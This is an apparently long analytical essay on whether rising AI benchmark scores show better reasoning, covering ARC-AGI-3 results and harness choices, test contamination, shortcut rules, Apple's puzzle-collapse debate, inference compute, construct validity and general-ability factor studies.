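ARC Prize originally used the second-best player on each level as the baseline. It switched to the median player because one lucky choice early in a level could decide who came second. At the same time, it raised the maximum score for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would lower the overall score less. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

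### From below 1% to 100%

Every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 got 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 got 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, which examined 160 recordings of their games. Often a model noticed what a key did but could not work out how to use it. In the painting game, Opus 4.7 knew by its sixth move which key turned the container and which one dipped it, but it never combined the two to copy the pattern. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade game *Breakout*. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game with a false theory of what clicking did, and kept to it on the second level, where it no longer worked.

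Scores then rose very quickly. The table gives a selection from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% |

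The first row is evidence against treating ARC-AGI-2 as a measure of general learning ability, because a model can be good at solving grid puzzles and still be bad at learning unfamiliar games. GPT-5.6 had almost mastered the puzzles but did badly when it had to find the goal and the rules for itself. Four months later, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, showed the same pattern.

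But the games were passed less than two months after GPT-5.6's score. If they had required some deep ability that language models lacked, developers would probably have needed much longer. Companies may already have been working on something close to the missing ability, since an agent using unfamiliar software also needs to explore and keep track of what it has learned. They may also have trained their models on similar games. Ning's private games gave some reason to suspect this of Opus 5, but they do not show how much of Astra's score came from such training.

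The scoring makes the rise look more sudden than it may have been. A model that completed every level but took 3.6 times as many actions as people would score about 7.7%, while one that matched people would score 100%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took the model's 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one game in ten, which can't be determined from the score alone. He was also impressed that the score was nearly 20 times GPT-5.5's, and reckoned that if the trend continued, models would master the test by the end of the year, which they did in September.

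GPT-5.6 was also at a disadvantage because ARC Prize's software discarded its hidden reasoning after every move. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% with settings that preserved the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is still far below the model's 92.5% on the grid puzzles, so the discarded reasoning explains only part of the difference. The same settings became much more controversial when OpenAI launched Astra.

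### Astra's two scores

Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model. Using it is like playing a game while forgetting everything after each move except what you wrote down. Astra scored 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter", which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize published the results at each level of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it acts.

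| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098, perhaps because a model that retains its earlier conclusions doesn't have to work them out again. In the standard harness, Astra scored lower with low effort than with none. A model that does no hidden reasoning may do more of its reasoning in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

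ARC Prize defends the standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with only its own notes. When it released the test, ARC Prize also had good reason to distrust custom harnesses. With one from researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one public game, which a person had in effect solved for it. On another game it scored 0%, the same as without the harness.

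The adapter is different because it contains no advice about the games, and it raised Astra's score on private games that OpenAI had not seen. Chollet had drawn this distinction in July, when he ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepted general settings available to every customer, provided that testers reported them and the cost. The people in ARC Prize's study remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so the adapter also gives Astra conditions closer to theirs, which matters if the aim is to compare Astra with people.

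Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the complaint that rival developers could not use the adapter. But TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter relies on documented features any developer can use with OpenAI's models. Other companies now have equivalents. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one, according to Faisal.

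The adapter score is a reasonable measure of what Astra can do, but a poor one for comparing it with earlier models. Many reports, including TNW's own first article, set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. With preserved reasoning for both, it rose from 38.3% (OpenAI's own figure) to 99.9%. Either way, the gain was very large for two months. The choice of harness can also change which model is ahead. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra had the only perfect score with an adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness, by 81.2% to 70.3%.

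### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games, because it thought they would need far more exploration. That proved true of brute-force methods, but the leading language models usually play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

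By ARC Prize's measure, Astra learned these games at least as efficiently as people, which is the closest anyone has come to meeting ARC Prize's definition of AGI on any test. But action efficiency covers only part of Chollet's formula, because it counts the experience a player gains during the game and leaves out the priors. Astra may have practiced on thousands of similar games in training, in which case its few actions partly reflect earlier learning. People also bring experience, and many have played video games since childhood. Chollet restricted the games to very basic knowledge to make the comparison fair, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how well this worked for Astra.

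*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that these rules count only actions in the game, so a system can also compute for as long as it likes before each one. Astra's 99.9% cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human participants about $13 per attempt. That difference matters to anyone who wants to use Astra, but it has little bearing on Chollet's definition, which also leaves out computation.

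ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize gives two reasons. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

Critics see this as an old habit. In the spring of 2026, a poster in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* predicted that language models would start to do well on ARC-AGI-3, believers would announce that AGI was moments away, and cynics would scoff. The poster expected Chollet to say that the companies had gamed the test, and then to release ARC-AGI-4.

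Most of this came true. ARC-AGI-4 is on the way, and Brockman announced the AGI era based on results like Astra's. But ARC Prize did not accuse OpenAI of gaming the test. It called Astra's results a major milestone and said the model had surpassed human efficiency.

The usual defense is that passing each version was necessary for AGI but never sufficient. ARC Prize can show that it took this position before the results came in. In December 2024, when o3 passed the first version, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, one should expect a new test after every success, and AI makes progress as such tests become harder to create.

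The defense is sound but limited. ARC Prize has also changed the rules of ARC-AGI-3 twice since its release, and both changes helped the AI systems. It made the baseline an ordinary successful player instead of the second-best one, and it began publishing adapter scores alongside the standard ones.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cited the nearly flat line of GPT scores on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence of slow progress, while maintaining that even a score of 100% would not show that a system was AGI. Both claims can be true, but scores have since risen, and anyone who took the flat line as evidence of slow progress should now expect AGI somewhat sooner. Soon after ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement on it would be real progress toward AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when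 AGI arrives*. He also expected it to be beaten, as the earlier versions were, though with more difficulty and at greater expense.

Chollet's standard for AGI is harder to defend than his tests, because nobody can prove that no further test is possible. The best available sign is how long each version lasts, which has fallen from five years to less than six months. Some of that fall is due to increased attention, since the big companies began to report ARC scores only in 2025 and had little reason to work on the puzzles before then. But we would also expect a fall if easy tasks that defeat AI were running out. The repeated visual mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* show that they have not run out yet.

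ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It is supposed to measure the "invention gap", which Faisal describes as the ability to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones. Whether it keeps the standard of the earlier tests will depend on how well people do on it. Ordinary people often invent small things, such as a rule for a children's game or a way to carry too much shopping, and tasks like these would fit Chollet's description of what AI still lacks. But if most people fail the tasks, ARC-AGI-4 will set a higher bar for AI than ARC Prize's own definition of AGI.

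## Whether higher scores mean better reasoning

Premise 2 of the argument is that higher scores mostly reflect better reasoning. But a model can also score higher because it saw the answers in training, found a shortcut, or learned a routine that works only on small versions of a problem, or because its developer let it compute for longer. Several of these causes can each account for part of the same gain. Researchers try to separate them by changing one thing about a test and checking how much of the score remains.

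### Fresh copies of old tests

Language models learn from a large part of the public web, so their training data may include any published test and forum posts discussing its answers. Searching that data would be the surest way to detect this contamination, but companies rarely publish it. Outsiders can instead write a new but otherwise equivalent test. A model that can solve such problems should do equally well on both tests, while one that has memorized answers should do worse on the new one.

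In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) introduced GSM1k, a copy of the popular school arithmetic test GSM8K with 1,205 new problems, all written by people without help from AI. Each writer looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. A second person solved it without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. They also removed problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8K, because models do worse with bigger numbers.

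If the new problems were harder than the old ones, scores would fall even without contamination, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets. They rewarded people for picking out the one new problem in a group of five, and people were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Other volunteers had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could, and on average they solved 4.4 of the new ones or 4.1 of the old ones.

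The worst-affected models did 8% worse on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old problems word for word also tended to have larger drops, as one would expect if they had memorized some of those problems. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so contamination raised some scores but didn't account for most of any model's score.

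Zhang and colleagues suggested that a model that reasons well enough can solve new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. They thought this more likely than that leading developers had cleaned their training data more carefully. In the Mistral family, only the largest model showed no drop on the new problems, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, tests for memorization by changing the details of existing problems. Suppose Maya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 7, which leaves 29. In a variant, Omar might buy 5 boxes of 14 and give away 9, which leaves 61. Another might mention that four of the pencils are a little short, which doesn't affect the answer, but a careless solver might subtract four. Many models did worse on the variants, and people often cited this as evidence that language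 models match patterns instead of reasoning.

That evidence now looks weaker. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found that the drop was statistically significant for only 8. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, which explained some or all of the drop in several cases. Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

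Contamination is still a problem, however. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some models also reproduced complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their prompts. Small changes can also make a task harder, so familiarity with the original tasks may not explain the whole drop. But the drops are larger than any Zhang and colleagues found, and the models are much stronger.

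Another method is to hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Reasoning helps little here, because the test-writer could have chosen many other wrong answers. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a similar test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three correctly guessed the hidden parts of existing benchmarks much more often than those of newly generated questions.

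Keeping a test secret doesn't fully prevent contamination. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) includes a "distributional" type, in which the questions are new but their pattern is so common in the training data that a model can skip the intended reasoning. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school arithmetic problems with one that has seen 10,000. The second model may solve the next problem with little more than habit, while the first may have to reason through it. Chollet has the same worry about practice on millions of invented puzzles.

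*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies which concluded that no method of detecting contamination is reliable in all circumstances. The paper infers that contamination can rarely be ruled out, and that this weakens any conclusion about ability drawn from a score. That is true of a single score on a public test, but contamination is less of a problem when several kinds of evidence agree, especially if one of them involves questions that had no known answers.

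### Problems with no answer to leak

A model cannot have memorized the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. In October 2026, OpenAI published results from testing a model on about 4,000 open mathematics problems. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. If it had only been remembering answers, it should have solved almost none, apart from a few whose solutions had gone unnoticed in old papers.

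The 9% is hard to interpret as a grade, because some of the other problems may be far beyond any current mathematician and "progress" includes results that fall short of a solution. Knowing how many problems OpenAI tried is still useful, because a company that reported only its successes could make a very low success rate look impressive. Epoch AI's list of 68 unsolved Erdős problems has the further advantage of being fixed in advance, so anyone can compare how many of them different models solve.

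Some of the solved problems are well known. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem came a month earlier, and Kelly and colleagues also mention a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers, in the proof-checking language Lean.

The models were trained on thousands of proofs and probably combined familiar techniques. Mathematicians do this too, and choosing the right techniques and fitting them together is a large part of mathematical reasoning. The amount of training is a stronger objection if AGI means learning as efficiently as a person, since no person needs to read that many proofs.

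These results greatly weaken contamination as a general explanation for the gains in mathematics, but it can still inflate individual scores. A model can be good at mathematics and still gain five points from leaked questions, which is enough to change which of two close competitors is ahead. The results also provide little evidence about subjects such as law or history, where there is no equally clear way to check a new answer.

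### Right answers from unintended rules

A model may also get the right answer by a method the test's designers did not intend. Most tests can't detect this because they grade only the answer. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) also asked models for the rule behind each answer and graded that too.

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles that are similar to those in ARC-AGI-1 but easier. Each puzzle tests one of 16 basic concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported scores of 25% for GPT-4 and 91% for people. By 2025, OpenAI's o3 was scoring about 76%. People scored 73% when Beger and colleagues counted only the first attempt at each puzzle.

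The researchers sorted the rules into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit them. In one puzzle, the answer was the color in the middle of a row. Models receive colors as numbers, and Claude Sonnet 4 proposed taking the least common numbers, sorting them and returning the second smallest. For a row of 3, 5 and 8, both rules give 5. For 8, 3 and 5, the middle color is 3, but Claude's rule still gives 5. Claude's answer to the puzzle was correct, so an ordinary benchmark would have counted it as a success.

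About 27% of o3's correct answers came with a wrong or unintended rule. The figure was about the same for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Models also tended to write about cells, rows and numbers, while people wrote about shapes and objects.

The difference between models and people is less certain than it appears from these figures. The researchers could not classify the rules for about 19% of the correct human answers, because people had written something unclear or nothing usable. If all of those rules were unintended, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the true figure could easily be well above 7%. People also saw colored pictures while the models saw numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given the numbers would use the same tricks as the models.

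The rule a model states might not be how it solved the puzzle. However, the answer grid matched the stated rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, including those with wrong answers.

Accuracy can also understate a model's reasoning. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it produced the correct grid for only 29.2% of them but gave the intended rule for 40.0%, so it often found the rule and then made a mistake in drawing the grid.

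A further test is whether a model's rule works on more than one new grid. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

If a model either understood a rule completely or not at all, those two percentages would be equal. The large gap means it often had a rule that was partly right, or had the correct rule and made mistakes applying it. The researchers reviewed all the puzzles by hand, and at least one model solved all ten grids for 69% of them, though some puzzles might still have been unclear. Qwen3.5-27B is a fairly small model that anyone can download, so its results don't show how a leading model would do.

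Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity, which tended to be similar for puzzles that called for the same operation, such as moving or recoloring an object, even when the grids looked different. This suggests that the models had learned some general ideas about the puzzles, though the researchers have not shown that the models use them to find answers.

The shortcut objection has held up better than the contamination objection, because few people have repeated this kind of check on the newest models. The ARC-AGI-3 games provide indirect evidence against the shortcut objection. A player with a false theory of a game usually wastes moves, and GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than people did. It may still understand the games differently from a person, which would matter in situations where the two understandings lead to different actions.

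### Apple's puzzles and the collapse in accuracy

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, June 2025), a paper by Apple researchers, reported that reasoning models fail completely when puzzles become large enough. It used four puzzles whose rules stay the same as their size increases. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number. In another puzzle, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there.

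Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size. A simulator checked every move. Accuracy was high on small puzzles, fell gradually as they grew, and then dropped to nearly zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the correct procedure in the prompt did not help. The researchers concluded that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

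Lawsen (2025) replied within days, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the experiments were at fault. Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three. The Apple researchers had included such cases and marked every model wrong on them. Lawsen also argued that models stopped early in the Tower of Hanoi because the full list of moves was so long. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When asked instead for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, the models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

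The point about the river puzzle is correct, and the Apple researchers removed the impossible cases from a revised version of their paper. The point about length is only partly right. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models had room to list the moves for 12 or 13 disks, but they began failing at seven or eight. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came at about move 40. On the river puzzle, models often failed with only three pairs, where the solution has 11 moves.

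Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by having Gemini 2.5 Pro give only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable river puzzles it did much better than Apple's results suggest, handling 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. But it struggled with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work, so the size of a puzzle was evidently a poor measure of its difficulty.

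A model's score can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, however many disks there are, and its mistakes are independent.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The model is equally likely to choose the right move in every row, but its score looks much like the ones Apple reported. A model can therefore score zero on a long puzzle even if it gets nearly every move right. However, a constant error rate cannot be the whole explanation for Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10 disks, and a constant error rate does not explain failures on an 11-move puzzle.

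If occasional slips are the problem, checking each move should fix it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and asked a model for each one repeatedly, until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the chance that the right one wins is

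P = pᵏ / [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

With p = 0.99 and k = 4, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves. Twenty disks take just over a million moves, so the chance of finishing without a mistake is about 99%. With k = 3, it is about 34%. Meyerson and colleagues completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error, and found that fairly small models without reasoning training were good enough.

This shows that language models can take part in very long chains of correct steps. But the researchers had already decided how to divide up the work, so the result gives little evidence about whether a model could have found that division itself or noticed that it needed one.

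Since then, models have solved research problems that require long arguments and mastered games that come with no instructions, so it is hard to maintain that there is a fundamental barrier at the level Apple found. The narrower finding, that a reasoning model can explain a procedure and still fail to carry it out, was sound for the models of early 2025, and newer tests show similar unreliability.

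### Longer answers and greater ability

Some of the gain in scores, including part of o1's gain on the AIME, comes from extra inference compute. A model that solves a problem on 10% of independent attempts has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. If a checking program picks the best attempt, the model will score much higher even though it has not improved.

A fair comparison therefore gives both models the same amount of computation. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models this way with versions that had no reasoning training, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. Both did about equally well on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The reasoning models did better on the 2024 AIME, and their lead was larger on the 2025 AIME. They also did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the models without reasoning training did as well or better on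 small ones. Both kinds failed on the largest puzzles, regardless of how much computation they had.

The lead on the AIME may have widened because reasoning training helps more on harder problems, or because ordinary models kept up on the older tests partly by remembering answers. People found the 2025 exam easier than the 2024 one, but models did worse on it, which suggests that contamination played some part.

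Reasoning training still has value despite the equal results on MATH-500. Counting a problem as solved if any attempt is correct assumes that somebody can recognize the correct attempt, but a user with a new problem has no answer key. An ordinary model that gives one right answer and 19 wrong ones is much less useful than a reasoning model that uses the same computation to reach the right answer once.

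The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that much of the gain from reasoning models came from letting them think for longer, and less from better reasoning within answers of the same length. He also pointed out that a developer pays once to train a better model, but longer answers cost more every time the model is used. If he is right, a record score may show what AI can do at a high price before most users can get the same performance.

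Whether a higher score from longer reasoning counts as greater ability depends partly on the purpose. We usually credit a mathematician with the ability to prove a theorem even if the proof took a month. Longer reasoning is more like this when the model uses what it learns from a failed approach to choose the next one. When the model makes many separate guesses and a program picks the best one, the process is more like opening a lock by trying all 10,000 combinations, which we wouldn't call good locksmithing.

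Models have also gained the ability to use extra time. An early language model given a million words of space would mostly have repeated itself. In the 10% example, ten attempts help only because the model sometimes succeeds, and extra attempts would not help a model whose chance on each one is zero.

Researchers can also test what models can do without the extra computation. *Think Fast* (2026) examines how long a task leading models can complete without writing out their reasoning. It cites a report by Ryan Greenblatt that recent models can combine two or three facts in this way, for example to work out where a given book's author was born. Longer answers cannot explain these abilities. But they are much more modest than solving research problems, so extra computation probably remains an important part of the most impressive results.

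### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

Contamination and shortcuts both threaten construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A construct is something we can't measure directly, such as reasoning ability, and have to infer from things we can measure, such as answers to questions.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two requirements from psychology. Tests of the same ability should give similar results (convergent validity), and those results should be more similar to each other than to the results of tests of something else (discriminant validity). If the models that do best on one mathematics test also do best on three others, that is encouraging. But if they do equally well on spelling and geography tests, the mathematics tests may be measuring little more than how large and recent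 a model is.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles about benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to see how well they justified the link between a test's tasks and the ability it was supposed to measure. They warned that when this link is weak, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading, which can lead to unsupported scientific claims and bad policy. They called for better practice and published a checklist for people designing new tests.

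A benchmark's name can hide a weak link between its scores and the reasoning it is supposed to measure. A test called "mathematical reasoning" might contain only school arithmetic with short answers. A model that improved at arithmetic would score higher, and a reader could easily conclude that it had also improved at finding proofs, even though the score was accurate and nobody had cheated.

AI has recently improved at competition problems, research-level questions and unsolved problems in mathematics. These tasks are quite different from one another, so the gains are good evidence that AI has become better at mathematical reasoning. They are weaker evidence of better reasoning in general, which includes judging a witness's story or working out why a machine has stopped. Few benchmarks test those skills, because it is hard to write an answer key for them.

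### Best and dependable performance

Even a valid test can measure a model's best performance when the model's users care more about its dependable performance. Kelly and colleagues designed *Humanity's First Exam* to show the difference. It uses families of four closely related questions, such as four about the colors of letters in a neon sign. Best performance means answering at least one question in a family correctly, and dependable performance means answering all four correctly.

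The five best models, which got 96% to 98% of individual questions right, all reached 100% on the easier standard for families. On the stricter standard, they averaged 86%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Among all 18 models, the gap between the two standards ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The weakest models could get nearly every kind of question right once but could not answer most kinds reliably.

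Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also wanted failures that would look absurd to an ordinary person, starting with examples that had spread on social media. The results therefore exaggerate how often models fail at simple tasks in general. But they selected the questions using models from the spring of 2026, and newer models still failed at some of the same kinds of question.

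More computation is only a partial remedy, because extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions, which accounted for most of the mistakes, than with text. A model that has misread a picture can reason about it for a long time without discovering the error.

A model's dependability can also vary with how people access it. Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for other software, while most people use a chatbot. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports how consistent models were when given the same test again. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, GPT-5.4's thinking version was 95.9% consistent through the API but only 77.5% consistent through the chatbot. The difference was much smaller on most of the other tests, and Claude Haiku showed hardly any difference on several of them.

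Small differences in reliability matter a great deal in long tasks. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will complete 20 steps without an error only 54% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will do so 90% of the time. On a chart of benchmark scores, the same improvement would appear as a 2.5-point gain near the top of the scale, where gains attract little attention.

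## Whether better reasoning comes with other abilities

Premise 3 is that systems that get better at reasoning usually get better at other kinds of mental work too. Something like this is true of people, which is why employers can learn a little about an applicant from a puzzle test even if the job involves no puzzles. Scores on different AI benchmarks correlate even more closely than people's scores on different tests, but possibly for a different reason.

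### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. Someone with a large vocabulary is more likely than average to be good at rotating shapes in their head. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between such tests at 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At 0.5, people who score two standard deviations above the mean in reasoning will on average score one standard deviation above it in vocabulary, higher than about 84% of the population, though individuals can differ a lot from that average.

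Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that would account for these correlations. In the simplest case, where each of k tests has the same correlation r with every other, the share of the variation in scores that lies along one dimension is

[1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

Studies of people usually find that a single dimension, the general factor or g, accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in test scores. For 12 unrelated tests, a single dimension would account for 1/12, or about 8%. For 12 tests with correlations of 0.45, it would account for about 50%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that psychologists get almost the same g from different sets of tests, and that it predicts job performance, education and health.

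Psychologists still disagree about what g is. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy, and others have suggested the speed or efficiency of the brain. In a rival theory from 1916, every test draws on many small mental processes, and tests correlate because they share some of them. In another, abilities help each other develop, as when a child who reads well picks up more words, which makes reading easier. If either of the last two theories is right, g summarizes a person's abilities without causing them.

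Under any of these theories, a reasoning test helps predict a person's other abilities, because people have similar brains and mostly grow up learning similar things. We can't assume that it does the same for machines. A pocket calculator, for example, is good at arithmetic but has no vocabulary.

### One dimension or several

Researchers have run the same kind of analysis on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of psychological tests. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, used 27 tasks and 29 models, mostly from the GPT-3 generation. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modeling (predicting the next word). Reasoning had a correlation of 0.51 with comprehension but only 0.22 with language modeling, and the sample was too small to rule out that the weaker correlation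 was zero. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modeling, so a change that improves one ability may damage another.

Ilić and Gignac studied far more models. They began with 3,862 from a public repository, removed near-duplicates, and kept 591. Their 12 tests covered mathematics, common sense, reading and specialist knowledge. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, and the average correlation was 0.73, much higher than in people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores.

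Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflected intelligence or achievement, so they named it "artificial general ability". A student who has read every textbook will do well in many subjects without necessarily being quick to learn a new one, and the same might be true of a large language model.

Later studies have mostly agreed that one dimension dominates. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Epoch AI used 39 benchmarks in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, and Krakauer had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks.

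| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one factor |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by one dimension |
| Epoch AI | At least 8 scores for each | 39 | About half by one dimension |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers used different methods and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. The tests also differed, and five tests of similar academic skills will naturally have more in common than 39 that include programming, video and computer games.

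Krakauer also used four of the tests to check whether the pattern had changed over time. One dimension explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models appeared. If confirmed, this change would count against premise 3, because it would mean that reasoning training had raised some scores more than others. But four models can differ along at most three dimensions, so the largest would explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores were random. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm the change.

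### A single scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI uses the common dimension to build a single measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. If several models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results reveal how much harder the new one is. Epoch AI can then compare an early model that took only the old benchmark with a recent one that took only the new one.

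The index now combines 41 benchmarks. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, the original GPT-4 scores 126.2 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162.5. GPT-5.5 Pro is less than a point behind Fable 5, well within the margin of error.

These numbers are good for ranking models but hard to interpret as amounts of ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares them to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. The steady rise of the index also doesn't prove that there is one underlying ability, because the method assumes a single scale from the start. The index predicts most individual benchmark scores well, which is better evidence for one underlying ability.

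A single scale of ability works much less well when it includes people as well as models. Most people find the original ARC-AGI puzzles easy but could do little better than guess on the PhD-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. GPT-4o scored only 5% on the puzzles but did much better on the science questions, so no single ranking of the two tests by difficulty fits both sets of results. Models can therefore be similar enough to one another to fit on one scale while having quite a different mix of abilities from people.

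### Why the scores rise together

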